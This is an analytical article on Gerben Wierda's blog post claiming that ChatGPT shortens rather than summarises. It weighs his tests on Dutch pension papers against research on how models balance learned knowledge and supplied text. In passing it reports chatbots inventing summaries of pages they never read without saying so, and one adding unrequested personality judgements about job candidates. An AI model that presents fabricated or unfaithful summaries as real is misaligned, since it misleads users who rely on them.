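# Gerben Wierda's post "When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind"

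## What did Gerben Wierda test, and what did he find?

"When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind" is a blog post that the Dutch IT architect Gerben Wierda published on 27 May 2024. Wierda argues that ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, mostly shortens a text when a user asks for a summary, and can lose the main point. He bases most of his case on ChatGPT's summary of a 50-page Dutch paper about pension funds. The summary left out the paper's proposal for a new body with the power to dismiss a fund's directors.

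Wierda, born in 1961, is an enterprise architect, which means he plans how a large organisation's computer systems fit together. *Gerben Wierda*, a profile from the IT architects' association Iasa Global, lists earlier posts as lead architect of the Dutch judiciary and head of forensic IT at the Dutch Forensic Institute. It then places him at APG, which manages about €500 billion for some five million members of Dutch pension funds. EAPAD's profile, also titled *Gerben Wierda*, gives his later role there as team coordinator for architecture and design. He also wrote *Mastering ArchiMate*, a handbook on a language for drawing such systems. On 10 October 2023 he gave a conference talk on ChatGPT and similar systems, which he presented as a non-technical but correct account of what the models do and how their errors arise. He therefore already had a view of these systems when he ran the tests,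 and he was working in the pension business.

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write by predicting the next piece of text, adding it, and predicting again. Developers first train an LLM on very large amounts of text, which sets the billions of numbers inside it, called parameters. These hold whatever the model has learned, for example about pensions or how summaries usually sound. When it answers, the model also uses its context, which consists of the instructions, any document the user has supplied and the conversation so far. Uploading a report for a summary adds it to the context but doesn't change the parameters. The summary draws on both the parameters and the context, and Wierda traces the failures to the balance between them.

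Wierda's thesis depends on the difference between shortening and summarising. Shortening a text means reducing its length without judging which points matter most. Summarising it, in Wierda's sense, means finding the essential points and stating them, which he says requires understanding the text. The results are sometimes similar. A news story puts its main point first and each later paragraph matters a little less, so trimming every part in the same proportion does little harm. But if a policy paper spends thirty pages on a problem and four on the remedy, the same trimming reduces the remedy to a clause or removes it entirely.

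Wierda has changed the wording of this claim since publishing the post. Werdmuller (2024), in a short link post also titled *When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind*, quoted it on 22 July as "When you ask ChatGPT to summarise this text, it instead shortens the text." In September Wierda put the sentence into the first person, so it now describes what happened when he asked. That is much easier to defend than a general claim about what happens when anyone asks.

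### The 50-page pension paper

For the main test, Wierda used *De governance van pensioenfondsen vanaf de stelselwijziging* ("The governance of pension funds from the system change"), a Dutch paper by Maatman, Melis and colleagues (2024) from Netspar, a research network on pensions and ageing. The paper is about who should be able to correct a pension fund that does its work badly, a question raised by the replacement of the Dutch pension system. Under the new law, employers and unions agree in advance on the rules for dividing a fund's assets, the fund's board loses much of its discretion, and the financial risk falls almost entirely on the members. Members can't discipline a bad fund by leaving, because participation is compulsory.

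The authors weigh two ways of keeping a fund in line. The first is external enforcement through rules, checklists, reports, and intervention by outside supervisors. They write that a focus on compliance is expensive, stifles innovation, and leads people to follow rules instead of using their own judgement. If a fund has to pay damages, its members pay for those too. The authors would rather strengthen the fund itself, with effective internal supervision, less outsourcing, and the ability to correct its own problems. Because the members now carry the risk, the authors think the members' representatives should hold the power to intervene as a last resort.

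That last resort is the *College van Belanghebbenden*, or Council of Stakeholders. It would replace two existing bodies that many people find hard to tell apart. Its members would be elected, and each candidate would have to show enough knowledge, experience or time for the work. Employers could have seats too. In this sketch, the Council would not make policy itself, but it would appoint the directors and the internal supervisors, two thirds of them on binding nominations from employers and employees. It could also dismiss any of them, or ask the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam, to investigate the fund.

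Wierda wrote his own summary of this paper, and a colleague had ChatGPT write another. Wierda found that ChatGPT's summary left out the Council, which he estimated took up about 25% of the paper's main text, and reversed the paper's view of regulation.

Wierda's figure of a quarter is close if it covers all the proposals, but somewhat high if it covers only the Council. The chapter of proposals fills 8 of the 41 pages of main text, just under 20%, and names the Council only in its last four pages. A two-page box after the main text adds draft articles on how the Council would appoint directors and supervisors.

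The Council matters regardless of the page count, though. Maatman and colleagues name it in their summary chapter, where they give it the final means of correction. Netspar's *De governance van pensioenfondsen vanaf de stelselwijziging* (2024), a one-page digest of the paper, lists the Council and its power to appoint and dismiss among five main findings. The digest's two-line "core message" for the pension sector, however, is about more complex administration and the need for stronger fund organisations. A reader could therefore rank the Council second, but it is hard to see how one could leave it out.

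The omission is odder because the document already had a two-page summary chapter that included the Council. Shortening that chapter would probably have kept the proposal, so "shortening" may be too generous a description of what ChatGPT did here, or at least an incomplete one.

The authors distrust compliance and outside supervision as the main way to discipline a fund, but they want the law to set out a fund's organs and the main rules for appointing and dismissing directors, which the government had left to the sector. In their introduction, they also ask whether the solution lies in more compliance requirements and stricter external supervision, and answer that it is probably a matter of finding a balanced mix. A summary that takes these pro-regulation passages for the authors' verdict on compliance reverses their view. This error adds a claim the authors did not make, whereas the missing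 Council is an omission of a central point in the source.

The text of the post does not name a version of ChatGPT, and in the spring of 2024 that name covered several models of unequal strength. One summary also can't show how often ChatGPT would omit the Council if asked again. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT *can* omit it when summarising a document that its authors had already summarised.

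### His own post, and Plato

Wierda next asked both ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise one of his own posts, "On the Psychology of Architecture and the Architecture of Psychology". This gave him an advantage in judging the summaries, since he knew what he had and hadn't written. On his site's front page, *Welcome to R&A*, he describes the post as being about the role that convictions play in human intelligence. It starts with advisers, who need to know what they are talking about and also need to convince others. Wierda argues that human intelligence is mostly "mental automation", which is fast and uses little energy but is "quick and dirty" and as hard to change as any other automation.

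Gemini's summary contained statements that were not in the post. Wierda reported in a September 2024 appendix that Gemini had not read the live page, which weakens what had first looked like more evidence for the thesis. When he pasted a passage directly into the conversation, Gemini summarised it well.

The same fault had appeared in ChatGPT three days before Wierda published his post. Willison (2024), in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, describes how Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT 4o the web address of one of his articles and asked for a summary. The Verge blocks ChatGPT's browsing tool, so ChatGPT should have replied that it couldn't access the article. Instead, it returned a summary consisting of invented details.

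Such a summary is a serious problem for anyone who relies on it, because the model hasn't read the document and doesn't say so. But a model without the document in its context can only write from its parameters and whatever is in the request, such as the page's title, so Gemini's first answer isn't evidence about how LLMs summarise. The second answer is mild evidence against the thesis, or at least against the unqualified wording of the title. The evidence is only mild because a single passage is much easier to summarise than a 50-page paper in which the proposal comes near the end.

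Wierda also tried Plato's *Protagoras*, the dialogue in which Socrates and the sophist Protagoras dispute whether virtue can be taught. Hardly anyone has written about the Netspar paper, a Dutch pension paper from January 2024, but people have been explaining and summarising the *Protagoras* for centuries, and much of that writing will have been in the training text. A model could therefore give a passable account of the dialogue from its parameters alone. A good summary is weak evidence that the model can summarise a text it is given, and if the summary were bad, it would be hard to tell whether the fault lay in the reading or the recall.

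### The 2011 paper on European pension law

For his last test, Wierda returned to Netspar and asked for a 500-word summary of a paper in English, *Regulating pensions* (2011), by van den Brink, van Meerten and de Vries. *Regulating pensions* sets out to refute the belief that pensions are purely a matter for each member state of the European Union. Van den Brink, van Meerten and de Vries accept that the EU has no specific power over pensions, but argue that it may legislate where the working of the internal market is at stake. The principle of subsidiarity, under which the EU acts only where member states can't achieve an aim well enough by themselves, had not prevented it from doing so. When the paper was written, the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a law on that ground.

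They then find that the IORP Directive, the EU's law on workplace pension institutions, is unclear and distorts competition. Insurers that offer pensions can face lighter capital requirements in one country than in another. German employers may keep pension promises on their own books, largely unfunded, while British schemes must hold assets to cover theirs in full. In some countries it isn't clear whether the directive applies to the pension scheme or to the institution that runs it.

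Van den Brink and colleagues propose regulating funds differently depending on whether their activities are economic or based on solidarity. Economic funds would follow binding EU rules on matters such as capital, governance and disclosure, as well as the ordinary rules of competition and free movement. National law would govern funds based on solidarity, such as those that accept everyone without selecting by risk. The EU would issue at most a non-binding code for these funds, and they would operate only within their own country. The authors expect this split to clarify member states' powers and prevent a race to the bottom among the economic funds.

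By comparison, ChatGPT's 500-word summary left out the main point, the division between economic activities under EU rules and other activities under national rules. It did include a sentence about a "constitutional dimension", a phrase that closely matches a section heading in the paper, "SGEI and the Treaty context: constitutional dimension". (SGEI are services of general economic interest, services with a public purpose that may count as economic activity.) A reader can learn the section's subject from that heading, but not its conclusions.

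ChatGPT's omission of the split is partly excusable, because the paper's abstract leaves it out too. The abstract lists the paper's topics and ends with the finding that the division of powers between the EU and the member states "is blurred and needs clarification", so a summary that relied on it would also miss the proposal. But the abstract is only about 125 words, a quarter of the length ChatGPT had to work with, and the paper's two-page conclusion states the proposal outright. The omission is still a less striking failure than the first one, where the authors' summary included the missing point.

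Wierda likens the effect of such summaries to a psychic's con, a comparison he credits to the writer and web developer Baldur Bjarnason. A psychic makes statements vague enough to fit almost any client, and the client supplies the details that make them seem precise. A sentence about the constitutional dimension of European pension law works in much the same way. It would fit many papers on the subject, and someone who hasn't read this one can't tell what is missing.

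The tests on the pension papers and on Wierda's own writing came out as follows.

| Document | System | Result | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maatman and colleagues, in Dutch | ChatGPT, through a colleague | Council of Stakeholders missing; view of regulation reversed | Shortening, plus one unsupported addition |
| Wierda's post on convictions | Gemini | Statements that the post does not contain; Gemini had not read the page | Unsupported additions |
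| Pasted passage | Gemini | Good summary | None |
| van den Brink and colleagues, in English | ChatGPT, 500 words | Split between EU and national rules missing | Shortening |

The evidence for shortening thus comes from the two Netspar papers, and both times from ChatGPT.

Wierda added to the post on 28 May 2024, the day after publication, then in September 2024, when he corrected the Gemini test, and again in the summer of 2025. One addition is dated 9 May 2024, eighteen days before publication, which must be a mistake. The front page of his site also lists a later post about a podcast that generative AI made from one of his own posts. He calls it an "AI-slopcast", from "slop", the common word for worthless machine-made content. His description there gives no particular errors, so it is an opinion of another format and not a further test.

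## Does his explanation of the failures hold up?

One of Wierda's two explanations for the failures is about how much text each point gets. If 35 sentences lead up to a conclusion and the 36th states it, a reader who follows the argument will keep the 36th. On Wierda's account, an LLM doesn't pick out that sentence, so the other 35 outweigh it and the summary mostly repeats the build-up.

The other explanation is that the parameters and the context both influence the words of a summary, and either can dominate. On this account, if the subject is familiar from training or the supplied text is short, the parameters dominate and the user gets generalities. If the text is long and the subject unfamiliar, the context dominates and the user gets a shortened version of the text. Both explanations reflect Wierda's belief that the models understand nothing of what they process.

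### 35 sentences against one

LLMs do have a step that settles how much each part of the context counts, which is attention. When a model works out the next piece of text, it gives every piece of its context a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It computes them with the formula

softmax(q·k/√d)

Here q, the "query", is a list of numbers that the model computes for the point it has reached in its writing. Each piece of the context has a similar list, its "key", written k. To get q·k, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so the total is large when the lists match well. Each list has d numbers, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. The model blends information from the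 pieces in proportion to their weights.

Suppose each of Wierda's 36 sentences counts as one piece, and the 35 build-up sentences each have a score of 0. Each of those adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum, for a total of 35. If the key sentence has a score of s, its weight is eˢ/(35 + eˢ). With s = 0, it gets 1/36 of the weight, about 3%, and the build-up outweighs the conclusion, as Wierda says. With s = 3.56, it gets half the weight, and with s = 5, about 81%.

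The build-up therefore outweighs the conclusion only if the model has not learned to score the conclusion higher. Adding more build-up doesn't change this much, because the weight grows exponentially with the score. With 350 sentences of build-up, the conclusion needs a score of 5.86 to get half the weight, only 2.3 more than with 35 sentences.

Training determines the scores, since q and k both depend on the parameters. A model can learn to recognise conclusions from many cues. Writers introduce their conclusions with phrases like "we therefore propose", put them under recognisable headings and repeat them at the end. Many training documents also contain their own summaries, which a model will predict better if it gives weight to conclusions.

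The toy case leaves out most of a real model, though. ChatGPT works on fragments of words and passes them through many layers. Each layer has many "heads", which are parallel copies of the attention step with their own queries and keys. A high weight in one head doesn't guarantee that a sentence will appear in the summary. The arithmetic shows that the 35 don't have to outweigh the rest just because there are more of them, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT did with the pension paper.

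Wierda's main example also fits poorly with the volume explanation. He estimates that the Council of Stakeholders takes up a quarter of the paper's main text, but ChatGPT's summary leaves it out. If volume decided what survives, roughly a quarter of the summary should have been about the Council. Even the four pages of the proposals chapter that name it make up a tenth of the main text, which would justify two or three sentences in a one-page summary.

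He could reply that the Council's share of the paper should be measured by theme, not by pages. The chapter of proposals discusses supervision, appointments and accountability, as does much of the rest of the paper, and only a few sentences are about the Council alone. By that measure, the Council is a small part of a long text about pension governance. That seems a fair reply, but if we accept it, the figure of a quarter no longer shows how large the omission was.

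Or he could appeal to the competition between parameters and context. People have written a great deal about regulating pension funds and almost nothing about a body that Maatman and colleagues were only proposing, so the parameters might have pulled the summary towards regulation. This would also account for the reversed view of compliance, which volume doesn't explain at all. But he would then be relying mainly on the second explanation.

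### Learned knowledge against the supplied text

Researchers call this competition a "knowledge conflict" and usually study it by giving a model a statement that contradicts what it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 models that a country's capital was some other city, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. They used 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries. The answer shows whether the model relied on its parameters ("Warsaw") or its context ("London").

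If Wierda is right about familiarity, models should be more likely to stick to what they learned in training about well-known countries than about obscure ones. Fouilhé and colleagues measured familiarity by how often a country's name occurs in ordinary writing, and found the expected pattern in 17 of the 31 models. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the experiment, familiarity made almost no difference. They suggest that a model trained on far more text may have stored even rare facts firmly, in which case familiarity would matter mainly for models that had too little training. Alternatively, their measure of familiarity may not match the text the Qwen models were trained on.

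Other influences were at least as strong. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant lowered reliance on learned answers by about 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family, but raised it by about 21 in one version of the Ministral models. Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance by 80 points according to the abstract, or 95 according to the results. Swings this large make it hard to predict from a document's subject alone whether a model will use the document or its learned answers.

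Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a similar test on larger commercial and open models. The 450 questions were mostly about films, books and other creative works, such as who directed a certain film. Jeripity Venkata sorted them into three equal groups by how many people looked up the subject on Wikipedia. In one condition, the model was given a single false sentence and then the question. In another, it first answered from its own knowledge, then was given the false sentence and the question again. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the false sentence.

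| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% |

The results for the sentence alone count against Wierda's account. If the parameters dominate when the input is short and the subject is familiar, they should easily override a single false sentence about a famous fact. In four of the five models they almost never did. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, following the false sentence much less often on famous subjects. In the other four, familiarity had a clear effect only when the model's own answer was already in the conversation, and even then it had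 hardly any effect in Gemini. Someone who uploads a report and asks for a summary is normally closer to the sentence-alone condition.

The instruction mattered more than anything else. In a further test on 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, and all five followed the false sentence almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge instead, they followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, though the same sentence was still in the prompt. A request to summarise a document is, at least implicitly, an instruction to use only that document.

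Fame may be the wrong property to measure. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a conference keynote paper, reports that a fact's popularity was not the best predictor of whether a model yields to the supplied text. Earlier work that Jeripity Venkata cites found a closer link with whether the fact changes over time, like the name of a prime minister. In Jeripity Venkata's own sample of mostly stable facts, however, popularity predicted resistance to the supplied text, while the number of edits to the subject's entry in the database Wikidata did not.

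Researchers are still considering ideas like Wierda's about familiarity. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a similar idea about a different kind of context, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The hypothesis is that a model relies more on this reasoning when it has learned less about the relevant fact, and that this explains differences between languages.

His claim about length holds up less well. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model, they picked 300 examples in which the model's own answer never varied. They then gave the model a passage containing a different answer, buried in growing amounts of irrelevant text. The longer the input, the more often the models gave the answer they had learned, which is the opposite of what Wierda's account predicts.

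He could object that irrelevant padding is unlike a 50-page paper that stays on its subject, and there is some evidence for this. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 word fragments elaborating on it, all 31 models followed the context more often, by a median of 19 points. Unrelated prose about plant cells had no such consistent effect. It raised one model's rate of following the context from 29% to 93% but lowered the rate in others by as much as 39 points. These results support only a narrower version of his claim, that more text about the point at issue strengthens the context.

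The best evidence for Wierda comes from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). They first established what each of six models consistently believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. Every model did worse on the contradicting passages, even when told to rely only on the passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on the absurd passages than on the agreeing ones. Even in a strong model, therefore, the parameters influence answers that should come from the document alone.

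The tasks differ, which may explain why Jeripity Venkata found near-perfect obedience to the text and Sun and colleagues did not. Jeripity Venkata's models could copy a name from one plain sentence, while Sun and colleagues' models had to interpret a passage, write an explanation and choose among four answers. When Sun and colleagues asked only for the sentence that contained the answer, the conflict made little difference. This bears on Wierda's distinction because it suggests that copying from a text is fairly safe, and that learned knowledge interferes when a model has to restate or interpret the text, as it often must in a summary. The reversed view of regulation could well be an error of this kind, if the training text contains more policy papers that call for supervision than papers that distrust it.

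However, these experiments all measured which of two conflicting answers a model gave to a short question, not how it summarised a text. ChatGPT left the Council out of its summary, though nothing in its parameters conflicted with the Council. A theory of conflict between two answers doesn't directly explain that omission.

Wierda's own tests also count against his explanation. The passage he pasted into Gemini was short, so the parameters should have dominated, but the summary was good. The Netspar paper has to be unfamiliar to explain the shortening, yet familiar to explain the reversed view of regulation. Perhaps pension regulation is familiar and the Council isn't, but unless someone measures that before seeing the summary, the explanation can fit any result.

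### From the ignored chapter to "no understanding"

ChatGPT left out the Council, although the paper's summary chapter names it. Wierda sees this as a sign that ChatGPT didn't understand the paper, since anyone who did would know that a summary chapter gives the main points.

There is a strong case for Wierda's explanation. A reader who understood that the paper was about who should be able to correct a failing pension fund would hardly leave out its answer, but ChatGPT did. It also got the paper's position on compliance backwards. Both mistakes concern the paper's argument, and a system that had picked up the vocabulary of the subject but not the argument could be expected to make them.

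David Chisnall argued in a 2024 post that summarising requires understanding, because it means discarding whatever doesn't contribute to the overall point, which takes value judgements. His example is the automatic email summaries from Microsoft and Apple. They drop the obvious signs of a scam, which take up few words but are what the recipient most needs to know, and present the scammer's message as important news.

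Durt, Froese and Fuchs offer an explanation of why LLMs so often seem to understand, and it is compatible with Wierda's view. They argue that LLMs model statistical patterns in how people use language, and that this use is intertwined with people's experience and understanding. Fluent, sensible output could then reflect the understanding of the people who wrote the training text.

Still, the step from the ignored chapter to "no understanding" is weak. People who understand a paper sometimes write poor summaries of it because they are tired or misjudge what the reader wants. And if a bad summary shows that ChatGPT lacks understanding, Gemini's good summary of the pasted passage should show that Gemini has some. Wierda would presumably answer that the good summary was an approximation that happened to come out right. But then neither summary is evidence about understanding, and his conclusion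 depends entirely on his view of how LLMs work, which he held before he ran the tests.

One can share that view and be more careful about what follows from it. In *Language writ large*, Harnad denies that ChatGPT understands, but also denies that anyone understands how it can do what it does. If Harnad is right, knowing that a model predicts the next piece of text doesn't tell us which tasks it will fail at. *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* goes further and argues that the charge of merely parroting statistical patterns needs more nuance. It takes a pragmatic approach to "real" understanding. On such an approach, what matters is whether treating a system as understanding helps us predict what it will do. In the spring of 2024, assuming that ChatGPT understood a 50-page policy paper would have misled Wierda's colleague.

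More ordinary causes could also explain the missing Council. The software around a chatbot may pass only parts of a long upload to the model, so the summary chapter may never have been in the context. Gemini's unread web page shows how easily a user can be wrong about this. LLMs also usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so a second attempt might have included the Council. Training could also be a cause. If developers reward summaries that human raters like, and the raters haven't read the whole document, a smooth overview will score well even if it omits the main proposal.

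Some simple tests could separate these possibilities, such as giving ChatGPT the summary chapter alone or repeating the request twenty times. The most informative would be to ask, in the same conversation, what new body the paper proposes. A correct answer would show that the Council was in ChatGPT's context and that ChatGPT could find it, but had not treated it as important when writing the summary. That would favour Wierda's diagnosis over the missing-text explanation, but leave open whether the cause was a lack of understanding or a habit from training that developers could correct.

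### Reasoning models

Since the post appeared, developers have introduced reasoning models, LLMs trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are ordinary text in a kind of scratchpad that users often don't see (Ronacher, 2026). Wierda devotes a later post to them, and on his front page he says they add "a certain depth" but no reasoning. He considers them one more "level of indirection" in the approximation, sometimes powerful and always costly.

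Some research tends to support his explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that models trained on nonsensical steps can still reach correct answers. Evidently, the written steps do not always show how the model reached its answer.

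But an added layer of approximation can change what a model is able to do, whether or not it counts as reasoning. In the study that Quanta Magazine describes, 40% to 70% of the steps did have more than a minimal effect. The extra text could also help with a summary. In the toy case, suppose the model first lists five candidate main points, including the paper's conclusion, and then writes its summary from the list. Even if it scores all five equally, the conclusion gets 20% of the weight on the list, up from 3% among the 36 sentences. But the model first has to choose the conclusion for the list, and Wierda thinks an LLM can't make that kind of judgement.

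## How did readers respond, and how strong are their objections?

The post spread through short recommendations that repeated Wierda's distinction between shortening and summarising without testing it. One of them, *Worth Reading* (2024), appeared on the computer networking blog ipSpace before the end of May 2024. The blogger had mostly given up on LLMs but still thought they might be good for summaries, and admitted to having been wrong. Wierda had also hoped at first that LLMs would be good for summaries.

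Werdmuller's link post of 22 July used the claim to advise newsrooms and product teams that were considering AI for "takeaways", the lists of main points that accompany an article. Werdmuller saw "a huge chance" that such lists would miss the most pertinent points. Two pension papers are thin evidence for such a strong warning. The risk is also smaller for ordinary news stories, which lose fairly little when shortened, than for essays that reach their conclusions late.

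The blogger Howard reports that Alan Rusbridger was impressed by an experiment in which AI wrote key points to draw people into reading articles in *Prospect*. A missing point does less harm there than in a summary meant to replace the article.

On Lemmy, a network of linked discussion forums, commenters soon turned to the effort of checking AI output. One participant described an AI tool whose users rejected about a quarter of its output. Customers wouldn't pay anything for it, because a person still had to check every result and would probably get careless, since most of them were right. Summaries are especially hard to check because a reader can look up a doubtful statement but has to read the source to find an omission.

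Wierda felt that readers were quoting his sentence about shortening and overlooking his fuller conclusion, which also covers the generalities that come from the model's parameters, so he rewrote the sentence in the first person on 16 September 2024. He didn't change the title, which still makes the general claim.

The distinction has also circulated without Wierda's name. Periapt Games' *One more generative AI rant for the pile* (2025) repeats it and tentatively credits Baldur Bjarnason, from whom Wierda took the comparison with a psychic. It adds that LLMs fill the gaps in a shortened text with an average of what people have written elsewhere. This is close to the part of Wierda's conclusion that he thought readers were missing.

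### One attempt per paper

Wierda's evidence from ChatGPT consists of single attempts, which show little about how often it fails, and he states neither the model version nor the exact request. Suppose ChatGPT leaves out the main proposal in a share p of its summaries of long papers. The chance that one summary omits it is p, and the chance that two independent summaries both omit it is p². By the usual 5% standard, one omission rules out only values of p below 5%, and two rule out values below about 22%, because 0.22² is roughly 0.05. Twenty omissions in twenty attempts would rule out values below about 86%.

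Even this is generous to Wierda, because he didn't pick the papers at random, and people are more likely to write about a striking failure than about a decent summary. His practical warning can still hold if the failure rate is low, since someone who has to act on a paper can't accept losing its main proposal one time in five. But the claim that ChatGPT shortens *instead of* summarising requires a much higher failure rate, which two attempts can't establish.

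The missing version number also means that if a newer ChatGPT includes the Council of Stakeholders, nobody can tell whether the model has improved or the first attempt was unlucky. "Try a better model" is a common reply to complaints about LLMs. A participant gave it in a Mastodon discussion about summaries that Chisnall began, which was not a response to Wierda. The complaint there was about AI-written code comments that merely restate the code, and the participant said that Claude, Anthropic's model, could give pretty good explanations. That is a fair reply to a claim about all LLMs, but Wierda's colleague was using the product as most people do, without choosing a model for the task, and the post describes what such a user got.

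### Did ChatGPT have the whole paper?

The problem may have started before ChatGPT began writing, with its access to the text. In Nilay Patel's case, ChatGPT wrote a summary of an article that The Verge had blocked it from opening. Willison calls this a new version of an old fault, in which ChatGPT guessed a page's contents from its web address.

Patel caught the invention because he had written the article. Wierda's colleague didn't have that advantage with the pension paper. A chatbot can also fail to read all of an uploaded document, for reasons less obvious than a blocked page. Some chatbots cut long files into pieces and give the model only the pieces that best match the request. This works well for a question about the dismissal of directors, for example. But "Summarise this paper" doesn't match any piece particularly well, so the selection could easily miss the chapter that matters.

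In the test on European pension law, ChatGPT used the phrase "constitutional dimension", which appears in one of the paper's headings. A model given only the title would be unlikely to produce that phrase, so ChatGPT had probably received some of the paper, unless it reproduced the phrase from training. This doesn't show that it had received the conclusion, which contains the paper's proposal.

The best answer to the objection is that the cause makes no difference to the user, because the summary looks equally finished whether the software dropped the chapter or the model ignored it. This supports Wierda's advice to be careful, but not his explanation. If the text about the Council never reached the model, its absence from the summary isn't evidence of what LLMs understand, and better file handling would fix the omission.

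### What the request left out

A request for a summary doesn't specify what the summary is for. The blogger Tracy Durnell, writing about LLM summaries in general, argues that what we take from a text depends on what we already know and why we are reading it. Writing a summary for nobody in particular means assuming that every reader wants the same things.

The pension paper illustrates this. Netspar's digest, which gives a core message for the pension sector, doesn't put the Council first, though a member of a pension fund probably would. ChatGPT might have done so too if the request had mentioned a member's interests or asked what the authors propose.

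But only someone who has already read the paper would know to ask for the Council by name, and that person hardly needs the summary. A request can instead describe the reader's purpose, which is an easy improvement but not a dependable one. In a Mastodon discussion begun by Dan Sugalski, also not about Wierda's post, a recruiter described asking Claude to summarise job candidates' answers to specific questions. Claude left out details the recruiter would have pointed out to the hiring manager, and more than once it added its own judgements of a candidate's personality.

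Someone else in that discussion reported great results from a standard prompt. Another participant asked whether the prompt really contained a misprint that made one of its key instructions meaningless. The first person replied that it "definitely does what I want it to do". The prompt may well have worked, but if users can't tell whether a key instruction has any effect, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the summaries are complete.

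### Would a person have done better?

People also miss points, and Wierda did not ask several people to summarise the pension paper to see how many would mention the Council. In the Straight Dope message board thread *Why AI-generated summaries are not to be trusted*, one participant had ChatGPT summarise the abstract of a scientific paper about how much carbon dioxide the oceans absorb. The participant found the summary useful despite two mistakes that a person might also make, and would have given a student a B or B- for it.

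One of those mistakes was bigger than the grade suggests. The abstract gave the uptake as 2.0 petagrams (2 billion tonnes) of carbon a year, but ChatGPT wrote 2.0 billion tons of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide weighs 44/12 times as much as the carbon in it, so the right figure was about 7.3 billion tonnes. A student could make the same mistake, but a reader who relied on the summary would have a figure less than a third of the true one.

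ChatGPT kept the abstract's main findings, including the average uptake and the disagreement about trends. This is only weak evidence against a sweeping version of Wierda's claim, because an abstract is already a summary, and its authors have done the hard work of deciding what matters.

People also disagree about what a text's main point is. Howard calls the choice of key messages "highly subjective", even for simple management books. Van den Brink and colleagues left their own proposal out of their abstract, so a person who left it out of a summary would be making the same choice they did. In *Asides on AI prose quality*, a discussion on a forum for users of the programming language Julia, one participant used an LLM to condense another's comment and asked whether anything had been lost. The commenter replied that the summary had lost the central point. The commenter had complained that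 AI writing is badly organised and emphasises details over central ideas, but the summary turned this into a complaint about length.

The person who posted that summary evidently thought it was fine, but the other participant had written the comment and was better placed to judge. Disagreement about emphasis is a good reason to have several people judge a summary, and it weakens Wierda's case where the sources are divided, as with the paper on European law. It is a much weaker defence of ChatGPT's summary of the Dutch paper, because that paper's own summary chapter mentions the Council.

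Howard also says that we can often decide whether to trust a human summariser's judgement because we know something about the person, which is harder with an LLM. If a colleague had left out the Council, Wierda could ask why and get an answer about what the colleague had read and thought important. ChatGPT would also produce an answer, but he would have little reason to believe it described the real cause of the omission.

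A fair comparison needs human summaries of the same texts, and these are expensive to collect. Lyu and Ke (2025) found some already written in biomedicine, where researchers sometimes add a comment to a bibliography entry saying what the paper contributed. They gathered these comments into a dataset and compared them with one-line summaries written by open-weight LLMs. The models worked from abstracts, however, so the comparison can't show whether they would find a proposal near the end of a long paper. The comments also come from people citing a paper for their own purposes, and the paper's authors might have stressed something else.

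### Is condensing what LLMs do best?

Some experienced users hold nearly the opposite of Wierda's view. The web developer Laurie Voss (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that an LLM will probably be great at shortening text, so-so at producing about as much as it was given, and hopeless at producing more. Voss also advises developers to give a model the data it needs instead of relying on its training. This fits the rule of thumb, because everything a model needs to shorten a text can be in its context, while its parameters have to supply whatever a longer text adds.

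Voss and Wierda disagree less than they seem to. Both think LLMs can make a long text shorter. Voss's rule is about how much text goes in and comes out, while Wierda objects to which parts the model keeps. A developer who condenses thousands of routine documents may be happy with the results even if the model sometimes drops an unusual passage that a careful reader would keep.

Sugalski thinks LLMs drop the unusual passages in a text, and that these tend to be the important ones. He concludes, half-seriously, that an LLM summary is a good test of one's own writing, because if the summary is accurate, the text didn't have much interesting in it. Shiri Bailem replied that LLM summaries are more like high-powered skimming, and useful where exceptions don't matter. Bailem gave the example of Amazon's automatic summaries of customer reviews. Someone buying a dehumidifier wants to know what most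 customers noticed, and the summary can safely leave out one odd experience.

Sugalski also predicted that a model that had seen "this product is useful" far more often than "this product is not useful" would tend to turn the second into the first. Bailem replied with the summary for a less popular dehumidifier, which reported breakdowns, error codes and vibrations. This is only one example, but it counts against a strong version of the prediction. Another participant, Clare Hooley, offered a counterexample of sorts, a summary of camping stove reviews that listed boiling water very fast among the negatives.

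A tendency to drop unusual material would do the most harm in summaries of research papers and policy proposals, because their main point is usually something new. The Council, for example, was both new and central. In an essay, the unusual parts can be separate from the main points. When a blogger in the same discussion had an LLM condense a post about coffee, it kept the big points but cut some of the phrases that the author liked best.

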